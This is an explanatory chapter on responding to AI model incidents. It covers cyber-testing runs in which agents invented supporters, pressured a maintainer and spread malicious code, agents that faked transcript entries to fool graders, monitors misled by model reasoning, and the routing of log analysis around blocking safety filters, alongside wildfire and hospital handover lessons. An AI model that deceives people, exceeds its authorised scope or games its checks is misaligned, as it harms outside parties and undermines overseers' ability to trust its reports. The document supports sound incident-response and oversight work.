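That reading took hours and then days. The 122 runs contained more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run, according to *AI Security Incident Case*, an account by the security company NSFOCUS. AISI scanned them with software and had experts analyse them by hand. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Nine of those runs used Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and one used GPT-5.6 Sol. That is 21% of the Mythos 5 runs and 3% of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs.

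In the most serious run, the agent invented people who vouched for its malicious code and pressed the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. It also sent malicious emails. One agent left messages and accounts on a public website that later agents found and used. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

Several things helped AISI act quickly. The alert came on a weekday morning, and the people who understood the test were available to read its transcripts. The malicious code was on a public website, so there was little to argue about. Stopping the runs delayed some research but interrupted no customers and no expensive training. The agents were on virtual machines separate from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out.

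AISI caught the agent partly by luck. It had no monitoring designed to watch these evaluations as they ran, but its general security monitoring caught the agent because the agent used Tor. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The hour also counts only from the alert, which came three days after the activity began on 25 July. The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, judging by a timeline from AISI's technical report that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, probably noticed it before AISI did. He publicly warned the maintainer that the code was malicious while the agent was still active, and the agent had time to alter the code, argue with him and bring in a second fake account to support the first.

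AISI learned only through its review after containment that there were nine other runs and that some had used the wrong prompt. It also concluded that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models became more capable. OpenAI says AISI told it on 3 August about GPT-5.6 Sol's actions. That was six days after the alert and a day before both organisations published accounts. AISI kept its riskiest cyber evaluations on hold for about two months. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of the work.

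### Why teams hold on to a first reading

Malicious code on a public website left AISI's team with little doubt that something was wrong. Most odd results are less clear, and responders easily settle on an explanation that lets them carry on with familiar work. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) analyses an extreme case, a Montana wildfire that killed 13 men.

On 5 August 1949, 15 smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute to remote fires, landed near a small fire in Mann Gulch, where they were joined by a forest ranger who had been fighting it alone. Spotters on the plane expected the crew to control it by ten the next morning, which made it what smokejumpers called a "10:00 fire". The men ate supper, and one of them took photographs. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, scouted ahead and saw signs that worried him, but then he stopped to eat too. Weick argues that the sight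 of colleagues eating and taking pictures persuaded the men that the fire couldn't be serious, whatever their senses told them.

At about 17:40 Dodge saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was 200 yards ahead of them. He turned the crew round and led them up a steep slope, with flames 30 feet high gaining on them. He told them to drop their tools. Then he lit a fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down where it had burned, but nobody did. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two others escaped over the ridge.

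Weick also blames the collapse of the crew's roles. Normally the foreman led and chose escape routes, while his deputy walked at the back, repeated orders and made sure people had understood them. When Dodge went off with the ranger, the deputy led the crew. He was not used to choosing routes, and nobody took his place at the back. The men spread out, and one of them tried to take over. By the time Dodge gave his strangest order, the men were hardly organised enough to follow it.

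An investigation can lose its structure in a similar way. For example, the commander might go off to read an interesting transcript and leave the records lead in charge. If nobody takes over the records, the lawyer could have two versions of the timeline within an hour. Weick lists unfamiliar roles, unfilled posts and an unclear task among the causes of disorganisation, and a hastily assembled AI team is likely to have all three on its first evening.

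### How far to trust the Mann Gulch story

Weick reanalysed Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire* rather than investigating the fire himself. Maclean began gathering documents in 1976, more than twenty years after Dodge's death. He took the two other survivors back to the gulch and found that they remembered the minutes before they reached safety less accurately than what happened afterwards. A member of the official inquiry had also persuaded them and another ranger to change their testimony about when key events happened.

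Weick considers the evidence strong because it combines interviews, documents, site visits and mathematical models of the fire. But it is better evidence of where the men went than of what they thought, and nobody could ask the 13 who died whether they still believed in a 10:00 fire. The men moved quickly. An athletic fire specialist who later retraced Dodge's route as fast as possible took longer than they had to reach the place where they died. The official investigators believed that Dodge's escape fire would have saved them, which supports Weick's emphasis on why they refused to enter it.

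Later researchers have mostly shifted the emphasis of Weick's account without refuting it. Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020), in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, studied the deaths of 19 firefighters in Arizona in 2013. In their view, research since Weick has concentrated on what happens after *enactment*, in which people's actions help create the situation they then have to interpret. For AISI, this would mean looking at the earlier decision to give agents internet access. *A "worldview" of disaster*, a study of a 1994 fire in Colorado, instead emphasises an organisation's general outlook, which influences how its members interpret events. If that is right, assigning roles well on the night will help less than Weick's account implies.

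Mann Gulch is one disaster, and Weick did not compare its crew with crews that made the same mistake and survived. The case is a useful warning about how a team can fail, but it can't show how often teams fail this way or which remedy works.

Weick suggests four sources of resilience: improvisation, members who can reconstruct all the team's roles in their heads, wisdom (by which he means some doubt about what one knows), and respectful interaction. A commander can put some of this into practice by making sure each lead knows enough about a colleague's job to take it over for an hour, and by asking at fixed times, say 21:00 and 23:00, what anyone has seen that the leading explanation does not predict.

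He can also assign someone to argue against the leading explanation. This takes little effort, but a person who does not believe the opposing case may argue it half-heartedly, and colleagues may discount her arguments because she was assigned to make them. Giving her a specific task, such as finding a transcript that the leading explanation cannot account for, will probably help more.

Demir, for example, began to doubt his own conclusion when two accounts contradicted him, not knowing that both belonged to the same agent. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that he had been right. The test carried its own risk, and the agent briefly gained access to his isolated environment.

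### An owner for each explanation

The cause lead can assign each plausible explanation to someone who tries to find out whether it is wrong, so that the whole team doesn't spend the evening on the first explanation somebody mentioned. The invented case has five explanations, and the last column gives the result that would rule each one out as the full explanation.

| Explanation | Owner | Quick test | Time limit | Result that would rule it out |
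|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader error: the scoring program flagged harmless actions | Independent evaluator | Two people separately read six flagged transcripts | 21:30 | Both find a forbidden action in the same transcript |
| Misconfigured environment: the runs had the wrong settings or prompt | Log investigator | Compare the saved configuration of every run with the design | 22:30 | Confirmed forbidden actions occur in runs with the correct configuration |
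| Ambiguous instructions: the model broke no clear rule | Product engineer, called in from home | Three colleagues who do not know the results read the instructions and judge the flagged actions | 22:00 | All three say that the instructions clearly forbid an action the model took |
| The model took the scene for fiction | Cause lead | Read its reasoning before each forbidden action, then restart it from that point with simulated tools and clear signs that the setting is real | 23:30 | It acts in the same way despite the clear signs |
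| A real disposition to ignore limits | Training investigator | Search the model's other work, in training and in internal use, for similar actions | 23:30 for a first look | The behaviour disappears in reruns after the team fixes a fault in the test, and a wider search finds it nowhere else |

The evaluation owner is still an adviser, so she owns none of the explanations. Once the logs are safe, the log investigator stops working for the containment lead and starts working for the cause lead. Because the team is small, the cause lead has to own an explanation herself, and she should hand it to the interpretability researcher in the morning.

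Nobody has to reach a verdict by the time limit. At 22:00 the product engineer may report that two colleagues found the instructions clear and one did not. The cause lead then decides whether to spend another hour on the question.

Several explanations may each be partly right. Suppose that by the next morning two people have read all 19 transcripts and agree that the scoring program misjudged seven. Grader error explains those seven, but 12 of the 50 runs (24%) still need explaining.

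Suppose also that the instructions turn out to be unclear, so the team rewrites them and reruns the test. If the new wording made no difference, each rerun would still have a 24% chance of a forbidden action, and the chance of 11 clean reruns in a row would be 0.76¹¹, or about 5%. Eleven clean reruns would therefore be fairly good evidence that the wording mattered. They would do little to show that the model is now safe, since even 50 clean reruns are compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

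### The same explanations at AISI

Grader error does not explain AISI's incident, because a real maintainer had received real malicious code. The other four explanations were plausible, and AISI's investigation shows how hard they are to tell apart.

The wrong prompt made the task look impossible in some runs, which may have pushed agents towards more extreme methods. But AISI found that agents also misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions, so the wrong prompt cannot be the full explanation.

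Schneier (2026) read the prompt AISI had published and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models seemed to have found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. AISI agrees that it never told the agents how they could use the internet or told them to avoid deceiving people. According to OpenAI, the prompt did name the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, so they had some guidance about the limits of the exercise.

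Investigators needed experiments to test whether the model had taken the scene for fiction. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted Mythos 5 at the point where it was about to submit the malicious code. It worked from a summary of its earlier progress, to which they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model could then continue for up to 50 turns, with its tools simulated so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person.

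After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. With a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such a limit would normally appear in the prompt, where a model might take it more seriously.

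These results weaken both the ambiguous-instructions explanation and the simple version of the fiction explanation. They also make fiction and disposition harder to tell apart, because the model may call a scene fictional so that it can carry on with its task. Järviniemi and colleagues found evidence of such motivated reasoning. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file is not evidence either way.

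Human investigators can reason just as badly. If the model writes "this is probably a simulation" in a transcript, it may have believed the scenario was fictional, but it may also have been making excuses. The person assigned to each explanation should therefore look for results that a rival explanation would not predict.

AISI's tests of other models suggest that the problem is not limited to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5, a newer model, did better. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement in newer models is due to better training, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

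Someone should also be assigned on the first evening to investigate whether the model has a real disposition to behave this way, because undesirable shortcuts are common in tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. But AISI and Anthropic published their analyses on 23 October, nearly three months after the alert, and still left part of the question open. After a first look at 23:30, the training investigator can tell the commander whether to keep every copy of the model paused overnight, which is all he needs to decide by then.

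### A proposal for the first 72 hours

A 2026 proposal divides the first 72 hours after an AI incident into four overlapping periods. For the first six hours, the developer saves evidence before interpreting anything. Until the end of the first day, it ranks competing explanations but does not certify its own account, and an independent evaluator gets secure access to the evidence. On the second day, experts assess the behaviour and government officials decide how to respond, including whether to warn other developers. By the third day, the developer and officials should be telling the public whether access is paused and who is investigating.

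Its best idea is to keep uncertainty and disagreement in the record that passes from investigators to decision-makers. Investigators could write, for instance, that a model's actions are consistent with evading monitoring but that nobody has established whether it did so deliberately. Separating diagnosis from decisions also makes sense, since an alignment researcher has no special authority to judge how much risk the public should accept.

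The timetable is less convincing because it gives more attention to evidence than to containment, whereas AISI had ended every run within an hour. Officials should consider warning people whose systems are at risk on the first day, rather than waiting until the second. Independent access within 24 hours would be valuable, but AISI was still working out the scope of METR's review a week after the alert. A developer would therefore need to agree terms with an evaluator before any incident.

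The proposal is explicitly an early draft meant to attract criticism, and it rests on argument rather than evidence from real responses. OpenAI published its first account two days after its July alert, and AISI published seven days after its own, so these cases don't establish a particular hour for going public. A developer could test the timetable in an exercise based on AISI's incident, with the lawyer, an outside evaluator and a government contact on the call, and check which of them still lacks access to the transcripts at hour 24.

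## Reviewing very large records with AI assistants

In the invented case, the training investigator has until 23:30 to search the model's other work for actions like those in the flagged runs. Other teams have used the model for weeks, so there may be hundreds of thousands of transcripts. She has time to read perhaps a dozen, so she needs software to choose which ones.

Real investigations have the same problem. METR's three investigators had six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack, working from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents behind it. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if every transcript had only a million tokens, reading them all would take one person 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

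Dangerous runs are also rare and hard to recognise. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. Existing monitors help little because they flag most of the attacks that are a legitimate part of a hacking test. Irregular is doing more manual review, which it considers necessary but insufficient.

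### Dividing the work between software and people

An exact search, such as one for any public internet address, takes little enough computation to run on every transcript and applies the same test to each. An AI assistant can then read the matches and judge whether anything serious happened. People decide what to look for, read the worst cases themselves and check samples of the rest.

METR gave more of the reading to AI. It had GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts twelve times, each time with a different question, such as whether any agent had tried to alert a human. The assistant explained the context of each relevant passage and scored it from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the highest-scoring passages and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up what they found. The investigators then read selected extracts.

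People's reading time soon became the bottleneck. OpenAI raised METR's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and the AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. But the investigators had too little time to make much use of the final results from three of the twelve searches. A commander should therefore cut the number of questions before asking for more computing power. It also helps if the assistant quotes the exact passage behind every finding, so that a person can check it in a minute or two.

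Someone who understands the incident should write the questions. METR's early search for deception missed that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts. A later search specifically for tampering led to 96 cases.

### How Anthropic searched 141,006 runs

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on Tuesday 21 July 2026, and Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents that Thursday. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Staff stopped all cyber evaluations on the first day, when they saw that Claude might have reached it in some runs. By Friday they had identified three incidents, involving six runs. They notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July, and Anthropic published its report on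 30 July.

Reading all 141,006 runs at ten minutes each would have taken 23,501 hours, or nearly 12 working years. Anthropic instead used what it calls an agentic search, in which AI agents searched the runs. The speed mattered to outsiders because neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the break-ins.

The search also missed the set of runs that staff came across in August while gathering transcripts for METR. These runs included the fourth incident, which happened in January, three months before any of the others. Anthropic reported it in September but did not say how large the missing set was or why the agents had overlooked it.

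| Model | How it came to attack a real system | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Took over an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Took user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted a user's account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
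| Claude Mythos 5 | The exercise mentioned a software package that did not exist, so the model published one | Spread malicious code to 15 outside systems and entered a security company's database | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application | It recognised the company as real and stopped |

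SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* confirms that all four incidents took place in tests that Irregular had built. After finding the fourth, Anthropic stopped trying to guess which runs mattered and collected roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

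Staff already knew of all four incidents when they ran the scan described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, though the headline credits the scan with finding them. Finding them again was a useful test of the method but not a demanding one, because a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the scan's designers knew what these four looked like.

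### From a wrong setting to the model's own behaviour

On 30 July Anthropic still saw the incidents mainly as operational failures. It thought it was arguably reasonable for models that had been told they had no internet access to assume that what they found was part of the exercise. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three it had studied, had stopped on its own.

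By September Anthropic had found two faults in the models' behaviour, which it called *biased reasoning* (reading the evidence in whatever way lets the model continue) and *recklessness* (continuing a task even when this could do harm).

The evidence for bias in Mythos 5 is fairly strong. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each command output from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. But during the incident, the model had clearly said so after about 1% of its actions. The internal research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it first seemed, because the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns.

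Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without early forms of tasks that teach a model to respect limits. Employees found the version without the tasks more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

The misconfiguration is still part of the explanation, since Anthropic believes none of this would have happened in a properly isolated environment. Irregular puts more weight on the setup, saying that the incident with the shared company name involved models from a few of its customers and reveals nothing particularly notable about any one model. If several developers' models made the same mistake, the test probably led them into it. But the models may also share a tendency to treat anything they can reach as permitted, and Opus 4.7 questioned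 whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

The agents found three incidents in about a day, but Anthropic took another six weeks to reach its fuller explanation, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The findings of a fast search are therefore a good reason to stop tests and warn people, but a poor basis for announcing why a model acted as it did. Even the September account had to be corrected, because it first said the malicious package was online for about 90 minutes, when the July report had correctly said roughly one hour.

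### What a clean sample can show

People can check an automated search by reading runs at random. Suppose they read 3,000 of the 141,006 runs and find no incident. If a share *p* of all runs contained one, the chance of drawing 3,000 clean runs would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the 95% upper bound on the share of runs with an incident is about 0.1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the bound at about 3/*n* after *n* clean readings.

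Even with a bound of 0.1%, about 141 of the 141,006 runs could contain an incident. Reading 3,000 runs at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, or three weeks for a team of four.

Random reading is also a bad way to find incidents as rare as the six runs that Anthropic reported in July. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had a 12% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, people would have had to read about 55,400 runs, which would have taken more than 9,200 hours.

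The assumption of ten minutes per transcript is also optimistic. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its incident, so a reader would have to take in about three actions a second to finish that transcript in ten minutes. If readers recognise only half of the incidents they see, the bound doubles to 0.2%, or 282 runs.

The bound does not apply to runs that are not on the list. Every calculation above assumes that each run had an equal chance of selection, but the runs that Anthropic's search missed had no chance. The search missed the January incident, so staff would not have found it even if they had read all 141,006 listed runs with perfect attention.

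Reviewers need a different record to check whether a set of transcripts is complete. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test them, METR picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. OpenAI ran a larger version of this test and found that the transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, and this time METR traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and six more to the agent that probably wrote them.

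METR concluded that the agents in its final set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. With one failure in 100, the sample alone supports a figure of at least about 95%, so "well over" is slightly too strong, but the improvement on 30% is clear.

A developer could do the same with network logs by picking outgoing connections at random and finding the run that made each one. This is a job for an infrastructure engineer who did not compile the original list. A second person could also compile the list from scratch, which is roughly how Anthropic came across its missing transcripts.

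### When the assistant is a suspect

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which about 5% of the agents were also GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all the others ran on an internal model that OpenAI had since locked away. METR did not catch the assistant lying, but said it could not rule out that some of the assistant's analysis was deliberately misleading. One worry was that reading so many transcripts of cooperating agents might make the assistant more likely to collude with them.

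The AI agents made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the inquiry could not have been completed in six days without AI.

The assistant also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-looking description. The assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had another AI agent review the episode, that agent replied that the summary might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

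A second copy of the same model therefore adds little as a check. The team should use a model from another developer, or at least from a different family, and have a person read the cases where the two disagree. If each assistant misses 20% of incidents and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. But models learn from similar text and probably share some blind spots, so the true figure will lie between 4% and 20%.

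The team can also vary what each assistant sees. One of Anthropic's monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it was causing. It therefore makes sense to run assistants both with and without the reasoning.

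People provide the other check. They should read their samples *blind*, before they know what the assistant concluded, because a reader who has already seen "no concerns" will tend to find none. Anthropic could not check every verdict by hand, so it trusts comparisons between two conditions more than any single rate. An assistant that flags too much will usually do so in both conditions, so the difference between them is still informative.

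### When the assistant refuses

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an unexpected problem with using AI to analyse the attack log. The responders first tried leading models through commercial services, but the log was full of real attack commands. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face does not name the models. Fortune (2026) refers to one unnamed model from a leading American company, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

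The responders turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they ran on their own hardware. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the log inside the company.

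Filters can also stop insiders. They hindered METR even at OpenAI's offices, until the company provided access without them. Anthropic found that the filters on three of its recent models reacted within the first 7,000 tokens of each incident transcript it tested, probably because the instructions themselves described a hacking exercise. An investigator who pasted such a transcript into the public product would probably be stopped within the first few pages.

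A developer should make one person responsible for arranging access before an incident. That person should obtain exemptions from outside providers, install an open-weight model on the company's own machines, and test both every few months with the log of an old incident. Hugging Face gives much the same advice about having a model ready, and has since joined OpenAI's trusted access programme for cyber defence. A frontier developer can switch off its own filters, but someone on duty at night needs the authority to do it, so the commander's letter of delegation should include that authority.

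An assistant without filters will read working attack code and messages that tell agents what to do, and it might follow those instructions. It should therefore work only on copies of the records and have no internet access.

### When someone has altered the record

About 7% of METR's transcripts contained commands or results that an agent had faked. The agents did this to fool the program that scored their test, and METR found little sign that they were trying to deceive people. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments. More careful ones would be harder to find, and METR's search missed at least one case that the investigators knew about from another source.

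Gaps were more common than fakes, and most transcripts were missing a little activity, often because a machine had reset and wiped its recent history. Agents also tried to delete messages from the board. METR saw no attempt succeed, but it could not be certain that none had, because agents had obtained administrator rights over the server before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July.

Investigators can check the transcripts against logs that the agents could not change, such as those from network equipment or from companies the agents attacked. A security engineer who has not been reading the transcripts could pick 50 actions from them at random and look for each one in these logs, which can expose invented actions. The engineer could then pick 50 log entries and look for them in the transcripts to find actions that are missing.

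This requires the clocks to agree. METR's transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those times from moments when an agent happened to see the time. In tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. To check these estimates, they also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. A developer can spare its investigators this work by recording the time of every action on a separate machine.

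### The second day in the invented case

By the next morning, 12 of the 50 runs have been confirmed, and the cause lead wants a fuller search of the model's other work, a total of 200,000 transcripts. An exact search for similar commands narrows these to 4,000 transcripts, and an assistant from another developer's model family marks 90 of those as serious. Four readers have six hours each, enough for 144 ten-minute readings.

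| Group of transcripts | Size | Readings | Upper bound if the readers find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as serious by the assistant | 90 | 90 | None needed, because people read them all |
| Cleared by the assistant | 3,910 | 30 | 10%, or about 390 transcripts |
| Passed over by the exact search | 196,000 | 24 | 12.5%, or about 24,500 transcripts |

The small samples may reveal that the search is badly broken, but they cannot show that the rest of the model's work is harmless. The records lead shuffles all 144 transcripts together so that readers don't know which group each one came from.

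She can test the search more directly by adding 20 disguised copies of the confirmed runs to the 200,000 transcripts before it starts and keeping a private list of them. If the search finds all 20, it probably misses fewer than 15% of similar cases. If it finds only 12, the cause lead should fix the search before anyone spends six hours reading its results. The records lead then removes the copies so that nobody mistakes them for new incidents.

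## Handing over between shifts and commanders

By midnight, the infrastructure manager who took command at 18:20 on the first evening has been working for 15 hours, and so has the evaluation owner. They need to sleep, and the people who relieve them will start out knowing less than they do.

Assigned tasks usually carry over to the next shift because somebody has written them down, but doubts are often lost. A researcher who is 70% sure at 22:00 that the scoring program is at fault may write "scoring program at fault", and by morning her colleagues treat it as settled. The next shift also tends not to hear about unanswered questions, and a promise to ring another company before seven may exist only in the memory of whoever made it. When people lose track of who is doing what, two of them can end up copying the same log while another log expires. Information can also fail to reach the people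 who need it without any change of shift, as at OpenAI in July 2026, when leaders did not know what responders had recognised eight days earlier.

### How command changes hands

ICS has a standard procedure for transfer of command, when one incident commander takes over from another. In a model investigation, it would go roughly as follows.

1. The incoming commander looks at the incident for herself. She reads the log and one or two of the worst transcripts before anyone explains them to her.
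2. The outgoing commander briefs her face to face, or by video if they are in different cities. He covers what has happened, the objectives, the current plan, who is doing what, what help is on its way and what she may not decide alone.
3. He gives her a written summary. On the first evening, an updated copy of the briefing form will do.
4. They agree on an exact time. He makes every decision until then, and she makes every decision afterwards.
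5. They announce the change to executives, to everyone working on the incident and to any outside organisation that has been dealing with him.

If no handover time is stated, an engineer who needs permission at 00:20 may get two answers, or find that each commander thinks the other is in charge. At Google, the outgoing commander also tells the incoming commander explicitly that she is now in command, and stays on the call until the incoming commander confirms it.

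The new commander can also keep her predecessor's knowledge within reach by giving him another job, such as the evaluation owner's as test adviser.

The delegation letter should also name two commanders who may relieve each other, so nobody has to wake the chief executive for a routine shift change.

### The Yarnell Hill fire

On 30 June 2013, 19 members of the Granite Mountain Hotshots, a highly trained wildfire crew, died near Yarnell, Arizona. Command of the fire had passed to a larger team that morning.

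Lightning had started the fire two days earlier, high on a ridge with no road. It covered about half an acre, and the local commander, who was running a Type 4 response, decided to wait until morning to fight it. On Saturday afternoon the wind rose and the fire crossed a track that had been containing it. At about 17:30 a federal representative qualified to run a Type 3 response offered to take over, but the commander declined. That evening he ordered a Type 2 team. By Sunday morning the fire covered 300 to 500 acres.

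The new team's members arrived at different times. At 7:00 the outgoing and incoming commanders discussed the fire with those who had already arrived. The hotshots' superintendent took charge of one division of the fire and left his crew to its captain, so the crew also changed leaders that morning. The hotshots then set off for the ridge and missed the main briefing at 9:30. The new commander did not know they were absent. At 10:22 a radio announcement made the transfer of command official.

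Just over an hour later, the hotshots lit a small test fire to see whether they could burn off vegetation in the main fire's path. Aircraft dropped retardant on it twice and put it out, because the supervisor in the air did not know what it was for.

At about 15:50 the wind shifted and the fire began to move towards Yarnell. The hotshots were safe on burned ground. Some time after 16:04 they left for a ranch that firefighters had identified as a safety zone, probably to help defend the town. Others working on the fire believed they were still on the burned ground. Winds from a thunderstorm then turned the fire, and it overran them at about 16:42.

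### What the two investigations concluded

The State of Arizona commissioned the *Yarnell Hill Fire Serious Accident Investigation Report* (Karels and Dudley, 2013), whose main purpose was to help firefighters learn. The investigators deliberately avoided naming errors or violations as causes. They noted that the fire had gone through several transitions, from a Type 4 to a Type 1 incident, in fewer than 20 hours, and that everyone had struggled to keep pace. But they judged the management teams' decisions reasonable and found no sign of negligence.

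Wildland Fire Associates' *Granite Mountain IHC Entrapment and Burnover Investigation* (2013), which the state's workplace safety agency commissioned, is much more critical. The incoming team lacked several key people. Its safety officers arrived at 14:55 and 15:30, its planning chief came late in the afternoon, and its communications leader missed the morning briefing. The state forestry division gave the team no delegation letter, and nobody finished the complexity analysis until after the team took over. Wildland Fire Associates concluded that the two commanders never conveyed a coherent plan that everyone understood.

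Even so, the investigators do not list the handover among the four factors that they say directly contributed to the deaths. Those factors were extreme fire behaviour, the forestry division's failure to follow its own procedures for a growing fire, a strategy that could not succeed with the people and equipment available, and a risk assessment that nobody had adequately updated. The investigators come closest to blaming the handover when they say that the missing analyses would have improved it. Their evidence was also incomplete, because the US Forest Service would not let its employees give interviews.

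The transfer made the fire harder to manage, but it can't be blamed for the hotshots' deaths. They died more than six hours after the radio announcement. They had received a weather warning at 15:26, and Karels and Dudley found no sign that anyone had asked the crew to move. A planning chief might have given them a map, which Wildland Fire Associates think would have helped them judge the distance to the ranch. Nobody can know whether they would have stayed on the burned ground if they'd had a map.

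The retardant drops and the missed briefing are better evidence about handovers because information was clearly lost in both cases. An incoming commander at an AI developer should wait to take over until she has people for records and safety, or keep the outgoing staff in those posts. Someone should also list who missed the handover briefing and call them.

### What I-PASS achieved in hospitals

Hospitals hand over patients so often that researchers can count the errors. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of a method called I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Resident doctors, who are still training in their specialty, used it to pass patients to the next shift. Each letter of the name stands for one part of the handover, and the right-hand column below adapts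 each part to a model investigation.

| Letter | On a hospital ward | In a model investigation |
|---|---|---|
| I | Illness severity: how sick the patient is | Whether the model is contained and how much worse things could get |
| P | Patient summary: why the patient came in, what has happened since and the plan | What the model did, what the team has established and the current objectives |
| A | Action list: what the next doctor must do, or a statement that there is nothing to do | Each task with an owner and a deadline, including promises to outsiders |
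| S | Situation awareness and contingency plans: what may go wrong and what to do if it does | Open questions, doubts, and instructions for likely surprises |
| S | Synthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor repeats the main points | The incoming commander repeats the main points and asks questions |

It is worth writing "nothing to do" where that is the case, because a blank space could also mean that somebody forgot.

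The researchers collected data at each hospital for six months, spent six months introducing the method, and then collected data for the same six months a year later. They reviewed 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which an error harmed a patient, fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Handovers took 2.4 minutes per patient before the change and 2.5 minutes after, a difference that was not statistically significant.

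These results are impressive, but the study had no comparison group, so another improvement at the same time may explain them. The rate of harm that doctors could not have prevented barely changed, which makes a general improvement in care or a change in reporting a somewhat less likely explanation. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether the hospital had introduced I-PASS, but the doctors who classified the errors did not.

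Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six, and at two of the other three they rose slightly. Medication errors, about half of the total at the start, hardly changed. The largest drop in number was in a mixed category of "other and multifactorial" errors, so it is hard to tell exactly how the new handovers prevented them.

Besides learning the five-letter mnemonic, the residents attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and senior doctors watched their handovers and gave feedback. Starmer and colleagues cannot tell which parts mattered most, so a developer that only prints the mnemonic on a form, the easiest part to copy, may not get the same results.

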